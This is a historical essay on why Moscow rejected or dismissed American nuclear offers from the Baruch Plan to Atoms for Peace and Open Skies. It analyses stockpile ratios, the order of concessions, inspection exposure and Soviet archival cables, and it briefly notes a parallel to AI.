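# Why rivals dismiss a stronger power's offers as propaganda, from Atoms for Peace and Open Skies to AI

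## Who was ahead in the early Cold War, and how an equal offer can have unequal effects

The United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons between 1953 and 1955, when President Dwight Eisenhower made Moscow two offers whose terms were, on paper, the same for both sides. Atoms for Peace, which he proposed to the United Nations in December 1953, called for both countries to give some of their fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb or reactor) to an international agency for peaceful use. Open Skies, which he proposed to the Soviet leaders at the Geneva summit in July 1955, called for each country to give the other the blueprints of its military establishment and let the other's aircraft photograph its territory.

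Moscow took nearly two years to agree to join the atomic agency, and it rejected the Open Skies flights. Soon after Eisenhower presented Open Skies, Nikita Khrushchev told him it was impractical and primarily a propaganda move, according to the account Eisenhower gave a week later to the National Security Council (1955), which advises the president on security.

The Soviet Union dismissed American plans to turn bomb material into electricity and to make surprise attack harder as propaganda, even though the United States had ten times as many bombs. Part of the reason is that the same terms can affect a stronger and a weaker country differently. This problem arises whenever the country that leads in a technology, including artificial intelligence, proposes limits on it.

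Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied forces in western Europe in the Second World War, was president from 1953 to 1961, and John Foster Dulles was his secretary of state. After Stalin died in March 1953, it was less clear who led the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev headed the Communist Party from September 1953 to October 1964, and later taped recollections that were published in English as *Memoirs of Nikita Khrushchev*. Nikolai Bulganin, the premier, chaired the Geneva session where Eisenhower made his Open Skies offer. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, had also held that post under Stalin.

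### The balance of 1953 to 1955

The American warhead counts are official figures from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, which appeared only after the Cold War. The Soviet counts are less certain. Kristensen and Norris (2013) point out in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that Russia has released very little about its stockpile, so outside scholars have had to estimate it. The Soviet column below uses such estimates from CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, and the ratios come from dividing one count by the other.

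| Year | American warheads | American megatonnage | Soviet warheads (estimate) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 1,169 | 73 | 120 | 9.7 to 1 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339 | 150 | 11.4 to 1 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 200 | 12.1 to 1 |

As hydrogen bombs entered the American stockpile, its explosive power grew about fortyfold in two years, so the warhead ratio probably understates the gap.

A warhead also needs an aircraft that can reach the target. In 1953 a special subcommittee of the National Security Council estimated that the Soviet Union had about 1,000 TU-4 bombers, comparable to the American B-29 of the Second World War. A stripped-down TU-4 could reach any target in the United States, but only on a one-way mission. The crews had no combat experience and little practice in long-distance navigation. The subcommittee expected 20 percent of the bombers to turn back, 10 percent of the rest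 to fail for reasons other than combat, and 10 percent of the bombs dropped to be duds or gross misses. American defences in 1953 would shoot down only about 7 percent of the bombers that reached them. At those rates, roughly 60 of every 100 bombers launched would have delivered an effective bomb.

The weaker side could still do serious harm. The subcommittee put the worst case at 9 million American casualties in 1953, perhaps half of them deaths, though it thought the real figure might be half as large. Both estimates are for a surprise attack with radar as the only warning. Even then, the subcommittee expected the United States to strike back powerfully with atomic weapons and go on to fight the war successfully.

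American bombers had much less distance to cover than Soviet bombers because they could fly from bases abroad. The National Security Council (1953), in its October statement of basic policy, called these bases necessary for the effective use of American air power against the Soviet Union "for some years to come". Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, told the National Security Council (1955) two weeks after the Geneva summit that the industrial heartland of the United States lay much further from the Russians than Russian targets lay from American forces. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Soviet Courses of Action Through 1960* (1955), an intelligence estimate from that May, put the removal of the bases high on its list of Soviet aims.

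American officials disagreed somewhat about how well the Soviet Union could defend itself against an attack from those bases. According to the 1953 policy statement, it had a strong defence of critical targets in good weather. The CIA estimate was that Soviet air defences would improve but would probably remain unable, through 1960, to stop attackers from reaching critical areas. The same analysts put the Soviet economy at about one-third the size of the American one.

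The Soviet Union was still not the weaker side in everything. The CIA judged that its main offensive strength was its ability to launch large ground attacks on western Europe, and the National Security Council doubted that the Western forces there could stop a full-scale offensive from overrunning much of the region. This report therefore uses "leading power" and "trailing power" to mean the sides that are ahead and behind in the weapon or technology that the offer concerns.

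Secrecy hid much of the Soviet Union's weakness. The subcommittee put the Soviet stockpile at 120 atomic weapons in mid-1953, the same as the later scholarly estimate, though the later figure may be based on the earlier one. For mid-1955 it projected 300, which is 50 percent more than scholars now estimate. Khrushchev later exploited this kind of uncertainty with claims about his missiles. When American U-2 spy planes began to cross Soviet territory in 1956, Soviet radar detected them, but a public complaint would have revealed that Soviet forces could not yet shoot them down, as the State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960* explains.

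### Freeze and exposure

A freeze is an agreement that holds both sides at their present levels. If one side has 1,000 weapons and the other has 100, a freeze treats them identically but keeps the ratio at ten to one for as long as it lasts. If both sides instead donated equal amounts of bomb material from unequal stocks, the ratio would widen. Open Skies was not strictly a freeze, since it limited nothing, but Khrushchev objected at Geneva that it would leave armaments as they were.

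A freeze takes nothing from the trailing power on the day it is signed, but it removes the chance to catch up. How much the trailing power loses therefore depends on whether it had such a chance. American analysts thought the Soviet Union did. Their estimate of Soviet attack capabilities through 1957, now in the National Security Archive, described a nuclear programme that was still expanding and that aimed to reduce the American advantage. In 1955, a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave Eisenhower a timetable for how the balance would shift. In *Notes by Killian for Presentation to the President*, Killian later recalled that the panel expected the balance to move from "very great offensive advantage" to something less comfortable.

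The Soviet Union, however, only began to catch up in warheads after 1961. From 1953 until then, the American advantage varied between about eight and twelve to one, if one compares the Department of Energy's totals with estimates of the Soviet stockpile year by year. A freeze in 1953 would have left Moscow with a better ratio in 1955 than it actually had. *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, a table from the Atomic Archive, puts the ratio at about five to one in 1965 and 1.4 to one in 1975, and shows a larger Soviet stockpile by 1985.

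The absolute number of bombs matters as well as the ratio, and probably matters more. Judging by the ratio alone, a Soviet planner in 1953 who could see the next eight years should have been fairly relaxed about a freeze. But a country with 120 bombs has to worry that a first strike will destroy nearly all of them. By 1960 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,605, and a tenth of those would be more than its whole stockpile of 1953. The National Security Council predicted in its policy statement that once both sides had "atomic plenty" and the means to deliver it, each could do critical damage to the other and neither could reliably prevent retaliation. A freeze in the early 1950s would have stopped the trailing power short of that point, while the leading power was already close to it or past it.

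Stassen drew a different lesson from Killian's timetable. In August 1955 he told the National Security Council that the panel had assumed the Soviets would be more amenable while they were weaker and knew it. Eisenhower took this to be what people meant by negotiating from strength. The theory is reasonable if the rival expects to stay behind, but a rival that expects to catch up has a reason to wait.

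Equal terms also hurt the trailing power through exposure, the harm a state suffers when inspection shows a rival its weak points or its targets. How much an inspector learns depends on how much was hidden. Soviet readers could already learn a lot about American bases and budgets from newspapers, published maps and congressional hearings. The United States kept secrets too, including the size of its stockpile, but Moscow would have learned less from a flight over Nebraska than Washington would have from a flight over the Urals. According to *Open Skies*, a later study of the 1955 proposal, one purpose of the proposal was to reduce Soviet secrecy.

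Open Skies flights would have exposed Soviet weak points, spoiling any bluff about numbers. More dangerously, they would have exposed targets. At a meeting on 4 August 1955, while the Open Skies offer still stood, Eisenhower and General Nathan Twining of the Air Force discussed what American bombers would attack in the first month of a war, and Eisenhower agreed that they should knock out the Soviet long-range bomber force first. He meant the order of targets once a war had begun, and nothing in the exchange suggests that he planned to start one. But such a plan needed photographs of Soviet airfields.

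A similar problem arises with surprise attack, which Eisenhower wanted his plan to prevent on both sides. The subcommittee of 1953 had called surprise "the strongest weapon in the Soviet arsenal", and its estimates of damage to the United States depended on surprise. Removing surprise for both sides does more to weaken the side whose attack cannot work without it.

But the side with the smaller force also has more to fear from a surprise attack, and regular flights over American airfields might have given Moscow some warning that the bombers were getting ready. Dulles told the National Security Council that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain to escape a devastating reply, and that the plan could prevent such a war by making surprise impossible. If he was right, the Soviet Union stood to gain from the plan. Whether the gain outweighed the risk of exposing its forces depended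 on how likely Soviet leaders thought an American attack was, and on what Washington would do with the pictures.

### Whether the maker means it, and what happens if he does

A government that receives an offer has to work out whether the offer is sincere and, if so, whether accepting it is a good idea. People often treat these as one question.

An offer is sincere if its maker would carry it out if the other side accepted. It is safe if accepting it leaves the recipient no worse off than refusing, whatever its maker intends. An offer can have either quality without the other. For example, a leader might propose a freeze and fully intend to honor it, but the freeze may still be bad for the country that is behind.

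A little algebra shows how the two interact. Let *p* be the probability, in the recipient's eyes, that the offer is sincere. Let *S* be the value to the recipient of accepting a sincere offer, *I* the value of accepting an insincere one, and *R* the value of refusing. Accepting is the better choice when

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*I* > *R*.

If *S* and *I* are both at least as large as *R*, the recipient loses nothing by accepting, even if it thinks the maker is a liar. If *S* is larger than *R* but *I* is smaller, the recipient has to trust the maker enough for *p* to exceed (*R* − *I*)/(*S* − *I*). For example, if refusing is worth 0, a kept agreement 10 and a betrayal −90, the recipient needs to be more than 90 percent sure that the maker will keep the agreement. If *S* and *I* are both smaller than *R*, the recipient does better to refuse, however much it trusts the maker. A costly signal, meaning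 an act that an insincere party would not find worth imitating, can raise *p* but doesn't change *S*.

Khrushchev's reaction at Geneva may not have depended on trust. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote in the official record, *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), that Khrushchev said he was convinced of the president's sincerity but was still "100 percent negative." He may have called the president sincere only out of politeness. But a rival can coherently believe an offer is sincere and still reject it, so a leader accused of propaganda does not answer the objection by insisting on his good faith.

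### Four explanations of refusal

The simplest explanation for why Moscow dismissed the offer is that its terms would have hurt the Soviet Union even if Washington had kept them. This could be true even if nobody in Washington intended it. If this explanation is right, we would expect Moscow to have objected to the same terms from any country, and to have become more willing to agree as it caught up with the United States or as the terms changed to protect the weaker side.

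Alternatively, Moscow may have found the terms tolerable but doubted the intentions behind them. It could have suspected that Eisenhower wanted a refusal he could show to the world, or an agreement he could use and then drop. American officials had the same doubts about Moscow. In 1953 the National Security Council observed that Soviet "peace gestures" had so far required Moscow to give up very little, and might be meant only to divide the West. (It also said that the prospect of a settlement must not slow the Western build-up and so let the Soviets gain relative strength.) If doubt was the obstacle, sacrifices by the leading power should have helped.

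Rivals may also dismiss an offer out of bias against its source. Psychologists call it reactive devaluation when people value a proposal less because an adversary made it. Some suspicion is reasonable, because who makes an offer is often evidence of what it will lead to. Bias is only the part that the evidence doesn't justify, so it is hard to identify in a diplomatic archive. The best sign would be a government that rejected a rival's terms but accepted much the same terms from someone else.

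The remaining explanation is that Soviet leaders had reasons of doctrine and domestic politics to reject American offers. American officials in 1953 thought that Soviet leaders believed the two sides were irreconcilably hostile, in part because of Marxism, and on that view hardly any American offer could have succeeded. Politics at the top may have mattered as much as doctrine. CIA analysts believed in May 1955 that members of the small ruling group were still struggling for personal power, and a leader in that position takes a risk if he looks soft. They were right that no leader was secure. In June 1957, as the Cold War International History Project recounts, Khrushchev was in the minority in the Presidium, the party's ruling committee, and Molotov was among his opponents. Eisenhower came home from Geneva thinking that some of the Soviet delegates had taken his offer seriously. If domestic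 reasons were decisive, Soviet answers should have depended more on who was in power than on the terms offered.

These explanations can all be partly true, and a refusal alone rarely shows which ones apply. When Khrushchev dismissed the Open Skies flights, for instance, he asked Eisenhower in the same conversation to accept a Soviet inspection plan of 10 May, which would have put inspectors at ports and airports to watch for armies moving forward. The State Department historians therefore go too far when they attribute the rejection of Open Skies to a settled Soviet policy of refusing international inspection "in any form". Khrushchev may have expected Eisenhower to refuse. But under the Soviet plan, inspectors would have monitored troop movements, where the Soviet Union was strong, and most Soviet territory would have remained unphotographed.

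## The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents of both parties, presented the offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a twelve-country body created that January. Molotov, already foreign minister, directed the Soviet refusal, and he had good reason to interpret Eisenhower's later offers in light of Baruch's.

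Baruch took much of his plan from *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which the State Department had published in March. Because most of the work that leads to nuclear power also leads to a bomb, the report proposed that an international body own and run the dangerous plants. Any such plant in national hands would then be a warning in itself, whatever its stated purpose.

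### The order of the steps

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. One of its first jobs would be to survey and take control of the world's uranium and thorium. It would manage every plant that made dangerous quantities of fissile material, and it would license and inspect other atomic work, with free access for its staff. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its remaining know-how only once this system was working.

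Baruch set no dates and left the schedule to the Authority's charter. But his speech fixed the main order, and Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress with the same title, filled in much of the American reasoning. Step by step, the costs would have fallen roughly like this:

| Step | Cost to the United States at that point | Cost to the Soviet Union at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation and treaty | Some theoretical information, with almost no manufacturing know-how | A promise to stay out of bomb-making |
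| Survey and control of uranium and thorium | Control of its own ores, while its bomb plants keep running | Foreigners learn where its uranium is and can cut off its bomb project |
| International management and inspection of plants | Control of its plants, on a schedule still to be negotiated | Foreign managers and inspectors in the country, and no lawful way to build a bomb |
| Punishment without a veto | Its veto in atomic cases, in a UN where most members vote with it | Its veto in atomic cases, in a UN where most members vote against it |
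| End of bomb production and stocks | Its monopoly, and its main counterweight to the Soviet army | Nothing new, and it no longer faces American bombs |

The Soviet Union would have had to make its concessions before the United States did, and the Soviet concessions were harder to reverse. If the plan had collapsed halfway, the United States would still have had its bombs and factories, and the Authority's surveyors would already have mapped Soviet uranium. Barnard and colleagues had pointed out part of this to reassure Americans, in a text that Soviet officials could also read. They noted that all the working plants would be on American soil during the transition, so a breakdown would leave the United States with the advantage.

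Soviet officials could also read the covering letter by Dean Acheson, the State Department official whose committee oversaw the report. He wrote that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the new agency opened. Washington would decide later when to stop. Accepting the plan therefore meant trusting the Americans to take the last step after the Soviet Union had taken all of its own.

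Washington wanted this order because it had sent most of its soldiers home after the war, while the Soviet Union had kept a large army. Vannevar Bush, a member of Acheson's committee, argued that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviets militarily superior. Acheson wanted to see whether everyone was "playing pool" in the first phase before moving to the next. The consultants disliked writing this into their report because it implied distrust of the other side before talks had begun, but they decided that someone else would if they didn't.

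The finished system would have been much fairer than the transition to it. Baruch wanted the Authority's plants and stockpiles spread around the world, which would have put some within Soviet reach. He estimated that a country that seized such a plant could make a bomb within a year. American engineers would still have had more experience, but the two countries would have been far closer to equal than they were in 1946.

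Baruch added the veto clause himself. Acheson's group and the consultants chaired by David Lilienthal had unanimously opposed sanctions, which they thought unworkable. The clause applied to all five permanent members of the Security Council, but it is hard to see who would have punished the United States while it alone had atomic bombs. The Americans had themselves insisted on a veto when they helped draft the UN Charter, because they didn't want other countries to order their forces into a war.

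The clause may not even have added much security. The American delegation noted that Article 51 of the Charter already allowed countries to defend themselves against armed attack, and suggested a treaty definition of "armed attack" that included some preparations for one. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian whom Wu follows closely, thought the clause let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", because they could argue about the veto instead of control.

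A poison condition is a term that its proposer expects the other side to find unacceptable. Baruch's clause worked like one, but he seems to have proposed it sincerely. He considered penalties essential, and had wanted to propose disarmament in all weapons until Secretary of State James Byrnes stopped him.

### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order, starting with a treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons. According to Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the time, countries would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, while a committee studied how to make sure that everyone complied. Gromyko also rejected any weakening of the veto.

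Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have had to destroy all its bombs within three months. The Soviet Union, which had none, would have promised not to make any, with nobody in place to check. The Soviet side itself recognised that this first treaty did not guarantee a second one on control. The order of steps therefore favoured the Soviet Union, the same kind of unfairness Gromyko had found in Baruch's plan, which favoured the United States.

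The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, had a good reply, recorded in Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*. He pointed out that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, yet the major powers had continued their research and held large stocks before and during the Second World War. He saw little reason to expect that merely banning atomic bombs would achieve more.

In July Gromyko told the Commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He said that the Americans exaggerated the importance of inspection and that it was incompatible with sovereignty. The United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini atoll that same month, which probably made it harder for Baruch to persuade anyone that his country was preparing to give up its atomic weapons.

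Soviet negotiators later agreed to periodic inspections of the plants each country declared, but refused to accept permanent inspectors. The Commission's majority complained that the Soviet proposals virtually ignored secret plants, which mattered most.

### What Soviet officials told each other

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation at the UN talks, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who chaired the committee in charge of the programme. Skobeltsyn complained that the delegation was stuck in "passive defense", and that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. He wanted a more active policy. The historian David Holloway describes the letter in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

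In his first draft, Molotov did not take the advice. His *Cable Nos. 97-98* (1946), sent to Stalin from New York on 27 October, contained four points for a speech to the General Assembly. They made a ban on military atomic energy the first priority in reducing armaments and did not mention inspection. The next day Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. He also said, UPI (1946) reported, that Russia did not have the atom bomb. This was true, though his scientists were working on one. In the speech, Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly and warned that one side's atomic bombs might be met with atomic bombs from the other.

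On 7 November 1946, Molotov told Stalin in *Cable No. 198* that the American delegate and press were attacking the Soviet proposal because it contained no international control. He suggested adding a fifth point to create permanent control under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies.

Stalin agreed two days later, in *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (1946), but he wanted to separate two kinds of control. Control of the atomic ban "can and should be constant", he wrote. Control of general arms reductions should stop once countries had made them, because after that it was "not to our advantage". Molotov then drafted a text with two commissions, one temporary and one permanent. In *Cable Nos. 423-424* (1946) he advised cutting the words that showed the first was temporary, because they would make the Soviet position easier to criticise, and Stalin approved.

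The Soviet inspection proposal began as a response to bad publicity, but that does not settle whether it was sincere. In a secret cable to his foreign minister, where he had no need to pose, Stalin accepted permanent atomic inspection without complaint. But permanent inspection of a ban would have stopped the Americans from rebuilding their bombs, and the version his negotiators later defended would have posed little threat to secret Soviet plants. He wanted inspection to end soonest for conventional forces, where the Soviet Union was ahead. The Americans also wanted a schedule that favored them, with inspectors in place well before they had to give up their own bombs.

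The cables are also evidence that Moscow did not reject proposals simply because Americans had made them. Stalin suggested adopting American wording on control so that the whole text could pass as a "Russian-American proposal". In December he and Molotov accepted an American draft resolution on arms reduction as a basis for their own changes, and a UN committee adopted the result unanimously. The resolution was general and committed nobody to much, so Moscow gave up little by accepting it, but a government that dismissed everything from Washington would not have accepted it.

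None of these cables mentions the Soviet bomb project or discusses whether the Soviet Union would be safer under Baruch's plan. In the Wilson Center essay, Holloway concludes that the attention Stalin and Molotov gave to the talks does not show that they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted a bomb, and until he had one he wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. Criticising the American plan while offering a respectable alternative served that purpose.

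### Could any version have worked?

Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. But he added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Stalin was building a bomb because he expected the Americans to keep theirs, a more convincing American promise might have mattered, though not if he wanted one regardless.

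Some Americans thought their own government was the obstacle. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, urged Truman in July 1946 to seek an agreement even though Moscow might prefer to stall until it had caught up in atomic weapons, according to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*. After Truman dismissed him in September, Wallace blamed the impasse on Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance. In a later history of the talks, Joseph Lieberman suggested that Moscow might have been less opposed to foreign inspectors if Washington had recognised eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence. Wu calls this impossible to prove or disprove, which seems right.

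The Americans missed some chances. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control agency decide some matters by majority vote, which might have moved the argument away from the Security Council veto. Wu blames Baruch for not exploring this, but he had left his post on 4 January, so his successors deserve at least part of the blame. More seriously, the United States never said exactly what conditions would oblige it to give up its bombs. Bush had argued in early 1946 that other countries would accept the plan only if it had clearly defined stages. Defining them would have taken away some of the Americans' freedom of action, but it would have given Moscow specific commitments to hold them to.

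Even so, a better schedule would probably not have been enough. Truman told Baruch that July not to "throw away our gun" until the United States was sure that the rest of the world couldn't arm. Stalin was not going to stop arming while the United States had the bomb. Exchanging small steps, such as a few bombs for access to a few mines, might have reduced the risk to each side, but it would still have required Stalin to stop his project before he had a bomb.

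The two sides also disagreed about how long the American lead would last. American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years. Bush and James Conant, another wartime science adviser, had expected the American and British lead to last only three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The first Soviet test came in 1949, three years after Baruch's speech. Anyone in Washington who believed in a 25-year lead could think the offer was generous and that there was plenty of time to insist on its terms. The offer was worth less to the Soviet Union because it was much closer to having its own bomb.

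### What Moscow took from it

At the end of December 1946, the Commission approved a report based largely on the American plan, with ten countries in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman called the vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". Soviet leaders probably saw it more as a sign of how an international atomic authority would vote.

Soviet officials also continued to believe that a ban had to come before control. In a draft directive to their delegation in November 1948, they wrote that quotas on atomic production were useless without a prohibition of atomic weapons, and they again called for a ban when they answered Eisenhower in December 1953. They had also learned from Skobeltsyn's complaint, and no longer simply rejected American inspection plans if they could offer a plan of their own.

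The cables don't show what Stalin concluded about the value of waiting. His refusal led to some lopsided defeats, including a 40 to 6 vote in the General Assembly in 1948, but by the time the UN suspended the talks in November 1949, the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb.

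## Atoms for Peace, 1953 to 1957

Atoms for Peace grew out of a plan to tell the American public how dangerous the arms race had become. In January 1953 a State Department panel under Robert Oppenheimer, who had worked on the 1946 report behind the Baruch Plan, advised the government to be less secretive about nuclear weapons. Eisenhower liked the advice, and that spring his staff began to plan Project Candor, a series of short radio and television talks called "The Age of Peril", in which officials would describe the Soviet threat and the American arsenal. The staff hoped that a better informed public would support the cost of the arms race and that the talks would help deter Moscow.

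George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, objected that the government would be giving people grim facts before it could tell them what it planned to do. Eisenhower replied that a free government needs a well-informed public, but Humphrey had found a gap in the plan. In August the Soviet Union announced that it had tested a hydrogen bomb. Eisenhower sent questions to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who answered on 17 September in an *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities* (1953). The administration dropped the broadcasts and worked instead on a single speech that included a proposal.

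C. D. Jackson, whom Eisenhower had recruited from the magazine company Time Incorporated, was the adviser most concerned with how the speech would sound abroad. The historian John Krige quotes him in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* as wanting a "direct challenge to the Soviets' near monopoly of 'peace' propaganda". Atomic energy was a weak point in that propaganda. American monitors of foreign radio counted 101 commentaries on atomic subjects among the 112,040 that Moscow broadcast in a year and a half, according to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Nuclear Weapons in Soviet Propaganda* (1953). Most of the atomic material called for a ban on the bomb. Soviet broadcasters hardly ever mentioned peaceful uses, which the monitors found strange for a government that campaigned so hard for peace.

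Krige reports that in the planning papers, Eisenhower's aides also suggested that each side give an amount "X" of fissile material, set at a figure the United States could spare but "which it would be difficult for the Soviets to match". Moscow would then have to either match the American gift and have much less left for bombs, or refuse and look like the obstacle to peace.

### What Eisenhower proposed

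In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), Eisenhower told the General Assembly that he had first planned to say much of it to the American people, and the first half could easily have been a Candor talk. He said that the United States had set off 42 test explosions since 1945, that its stockpile was many times more powerful than all the bombs and shells of the Second World War combined, and that atomic weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status" in its armed forces. He added that even a vast superiority in numbers could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack.

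Eisenhower proposed that the "governments principally involved" begin at once to make continuing contributions of uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international agency under the United Nations. The Soviet Union had to be one of these governments. Each would contribute only as much as "elementary prudence" allowed. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for medicine, agriculture and, above all, electricity in countries short of power. Eisenhower expected the early contributions to be small. He left their ratio to private talks, in which he promised the United States would be "a not unreasonable or ungenerous associate".

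Eisenhower did not propose a ban on making or using nuclear weapons, or a cut in their number. Both countries could keep producing fissile material and make bombs from whatever they did not contribute. He specified no quantities or dates. He also asked for no inspection, which he considered a great virtue because the two sides could start before agreeing on a worldwide system of control. Baruch had wanted foreigners to survey Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything. Under Eisenhower's plan, no foreigner would have entered a Soviet mine or plant, so Moscow would have revealed very little beyond what the size of its contribution suggested about its stock.

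The weak part of the speech was its claim about the arms race. One of Eisenhower's four aims for the plan was to begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles. A small gift from a fast-growing stockpile would not do that, as several of the plan's supporters noticed. James Newman, who had been counsel to the Senate committee that drafted the American atomic energy law, applauded the speech but wrote that the pool had no bearing on the use of atomic weapons. David Cavers of Harvard Law School expected people to see the pool's limits soon, and wanted Washington to follow it with a standstill agreement freezing all armaments at their present levels. Both comments appeared in the Federation of American Scientists' *Atomic Log Jam Breaking?* (1954), a newsletter otherwise enthusiastic about the speech. The CIA's *Initial World Reaction to President Eisenhower's UN Address*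 (1953) recorded the *Manchester Guardian*'s warning that the agency would offer no new safeguard unless it had a monopoly of fissile material.

### The arithmetic of the pool

Two days after the speech, Eisenhower recorded his reasons for giving it in his diary (*Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower*, 1953). In the passage historians usually quote, he judged that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Russians and still improve its relative position in the Cold War, and even in a real war if one broke out.

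He was right about the ratio. Suppose the leading power has 1,000 units of material and the trailing power has 100, which is close to the real proportion in 1953.

| Leading power gives | Trailing power gives | Left in stock | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 and 100 | 10 to 1 |
| 40 | 40 | 960 and 60 | 16 to 1 |
| 80 | 40 | 920 and 60 | 15.3 to 1 |
| 120 | 40 | 880 and 60 | 14.7 to 1 |
| 400 | 40 | 600 and 60 | 10 to 1 |

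If the leading power has a stock of *A* and the trailing power a stock of *B*, and the leading power gives *k* units for each unit the trailing power gives, the ratio moves in the leading power's favour whenever *k* is smaller than *A*/*B*. With a lead of ten to one, the United States would have had to give ten times as much as the Soviet Union to keep the ratio unchanged. An American who offered three for one could sincerely think the offer generous, even though it would increase his country's relative lead.

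Even the proportional contribution in the last row can weaken the trailing power. The ratio stays at ten to one, but the trailing power has 60 units left for bombs instead of 100. If its planners expect an attack to destroy nine bombs in ten, they can count on six surviving instead of ten. The attacker would also have fewer bombs, so it might destroy a smaller share, but a planner in Moscow would have been reluctant to rely on that.

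How much this matters depends on the size of the contributions. If the leading power gives 12 units and the trailing power gives 4, the ratio rises only to 10.3, too little to change either side's war plans. But Eisenhower wanted both sides to keep contributing, so the effect on growth also matters. The American stockpile grew by 534 warheads in 1954 and the Soviet one by an estimated 30. If each side had given up the material for 20 warheads that year, American growth would have slowed by about 4 percent and Soviet growth by two-thirds. If the United States had given three times as much, its growth would have slowed by only about 11 percent. Warheads are only a rough stand-in for material, since designs differ.

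The speech did not fix these numbers, though. Moscow could have asked for a ratio of ten to one or insisted on tiny contributions, but in the exchanges that the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* describes, it never bargained over the ratio. It complained that the contributions would be too small. That is an odd complaint from a government afraid of giving away too much, unless it wanted to hide how little it had. Arguing for a better ratio would have meant discussing the size of its stockpile with the Americans. The arithmetic shows that the plan could have hurt the Soviet Union, but there is no direct evidence that Soviet leaders refused it for that reason.

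### Moscow's first answers

The American ambassador, Charles Bohlen, called on Molotov on 7 December, the day before the speech, and asked him to give the proposals his attention. Moscow made the visit public on 12 December, according to the CIA's *World Reaction to President Eisenhower's UN Address*. Before Moscow officially replied to the speech, the Soviet broadcaster Boris Leontyev accused Eisenhower of threatening atomic war and making a "eulogy" of the policy of force. Andrei Vishinsky, the Soviet delegate, told the General Assembly that nobody could guarantee the peaceful use of atomic energy without an unconditional ban on atomic weapons. The French communist newspaper *L'Humanité* called the plan a new version of the Baruch Plan.

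Non-communists also called the speech propaganda. "Cassandra", a columnist in London's *Daily Mirror*, wrote that Jackson had instigated it as a move in psychological warfare, a claim that was at least half true.

The Soviet government's official answer of 21 December was much friendlier. Moscow was ready to join confidential talks if they also covered its proposal that the participants solemnly and unconditionally pledge not to use atomic, hydrogen or other weapons of mass extermination. The American columnist Walter Lippmann saw a concession in this. Until then Moscow had demanded a ban on making and possessing the weapons as well as using them, and now it would accept a ban on use as a first step. He took the change to mean that Moscow could accept nuclear weapons that a country kept only to deter or answer a nuclear attack.

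But the pledge, like the pool, would have affected the two sides unequally, even though its terms were the same for both. The United States relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the size of the Soviet army, so a promise not to use them would have weakened it much more than it weakened Moscow. The promise would also have needed no inspectors, because there would be nothing to inspect until someone broke it. Washington later replied that a promise on paper might even make war more likely, because an aggressor could hope that it would delay the use of nuclear weapons in the victim's defence. Each government was asking the other to give up, or at least reduce, what it found hardest to spare.

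On 29 December 1953, Dulles asked Bohlen to tell Molotov that he would welcome an early exchange of views on how to conduct the talks (*The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1953). In a note he gave the Soviet ambassador on 11 January 1954, Dulles suggested starting with the pool, on a modest scale, and promised to consider any Soviet proposal on nuclear weapons.

The next evening Dulles told the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that the United States would rely mainly on a great capacity to retaliate instantly, by means and at places of its own choosing. The policy soon became known as massive retaliation. In March 1953 Eisenhower and Dulles had already agreed at a National Security Council meeting that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" around using nuclear weapons, and in October the council had decided to treat them as available for use like other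 munitions. The minutes were secret, but Moscow could now learn much of the policy from Dulles's speech, which he gave a day after opening talks in which the main Soviet request was for a promise never to use such weapons first or at all.

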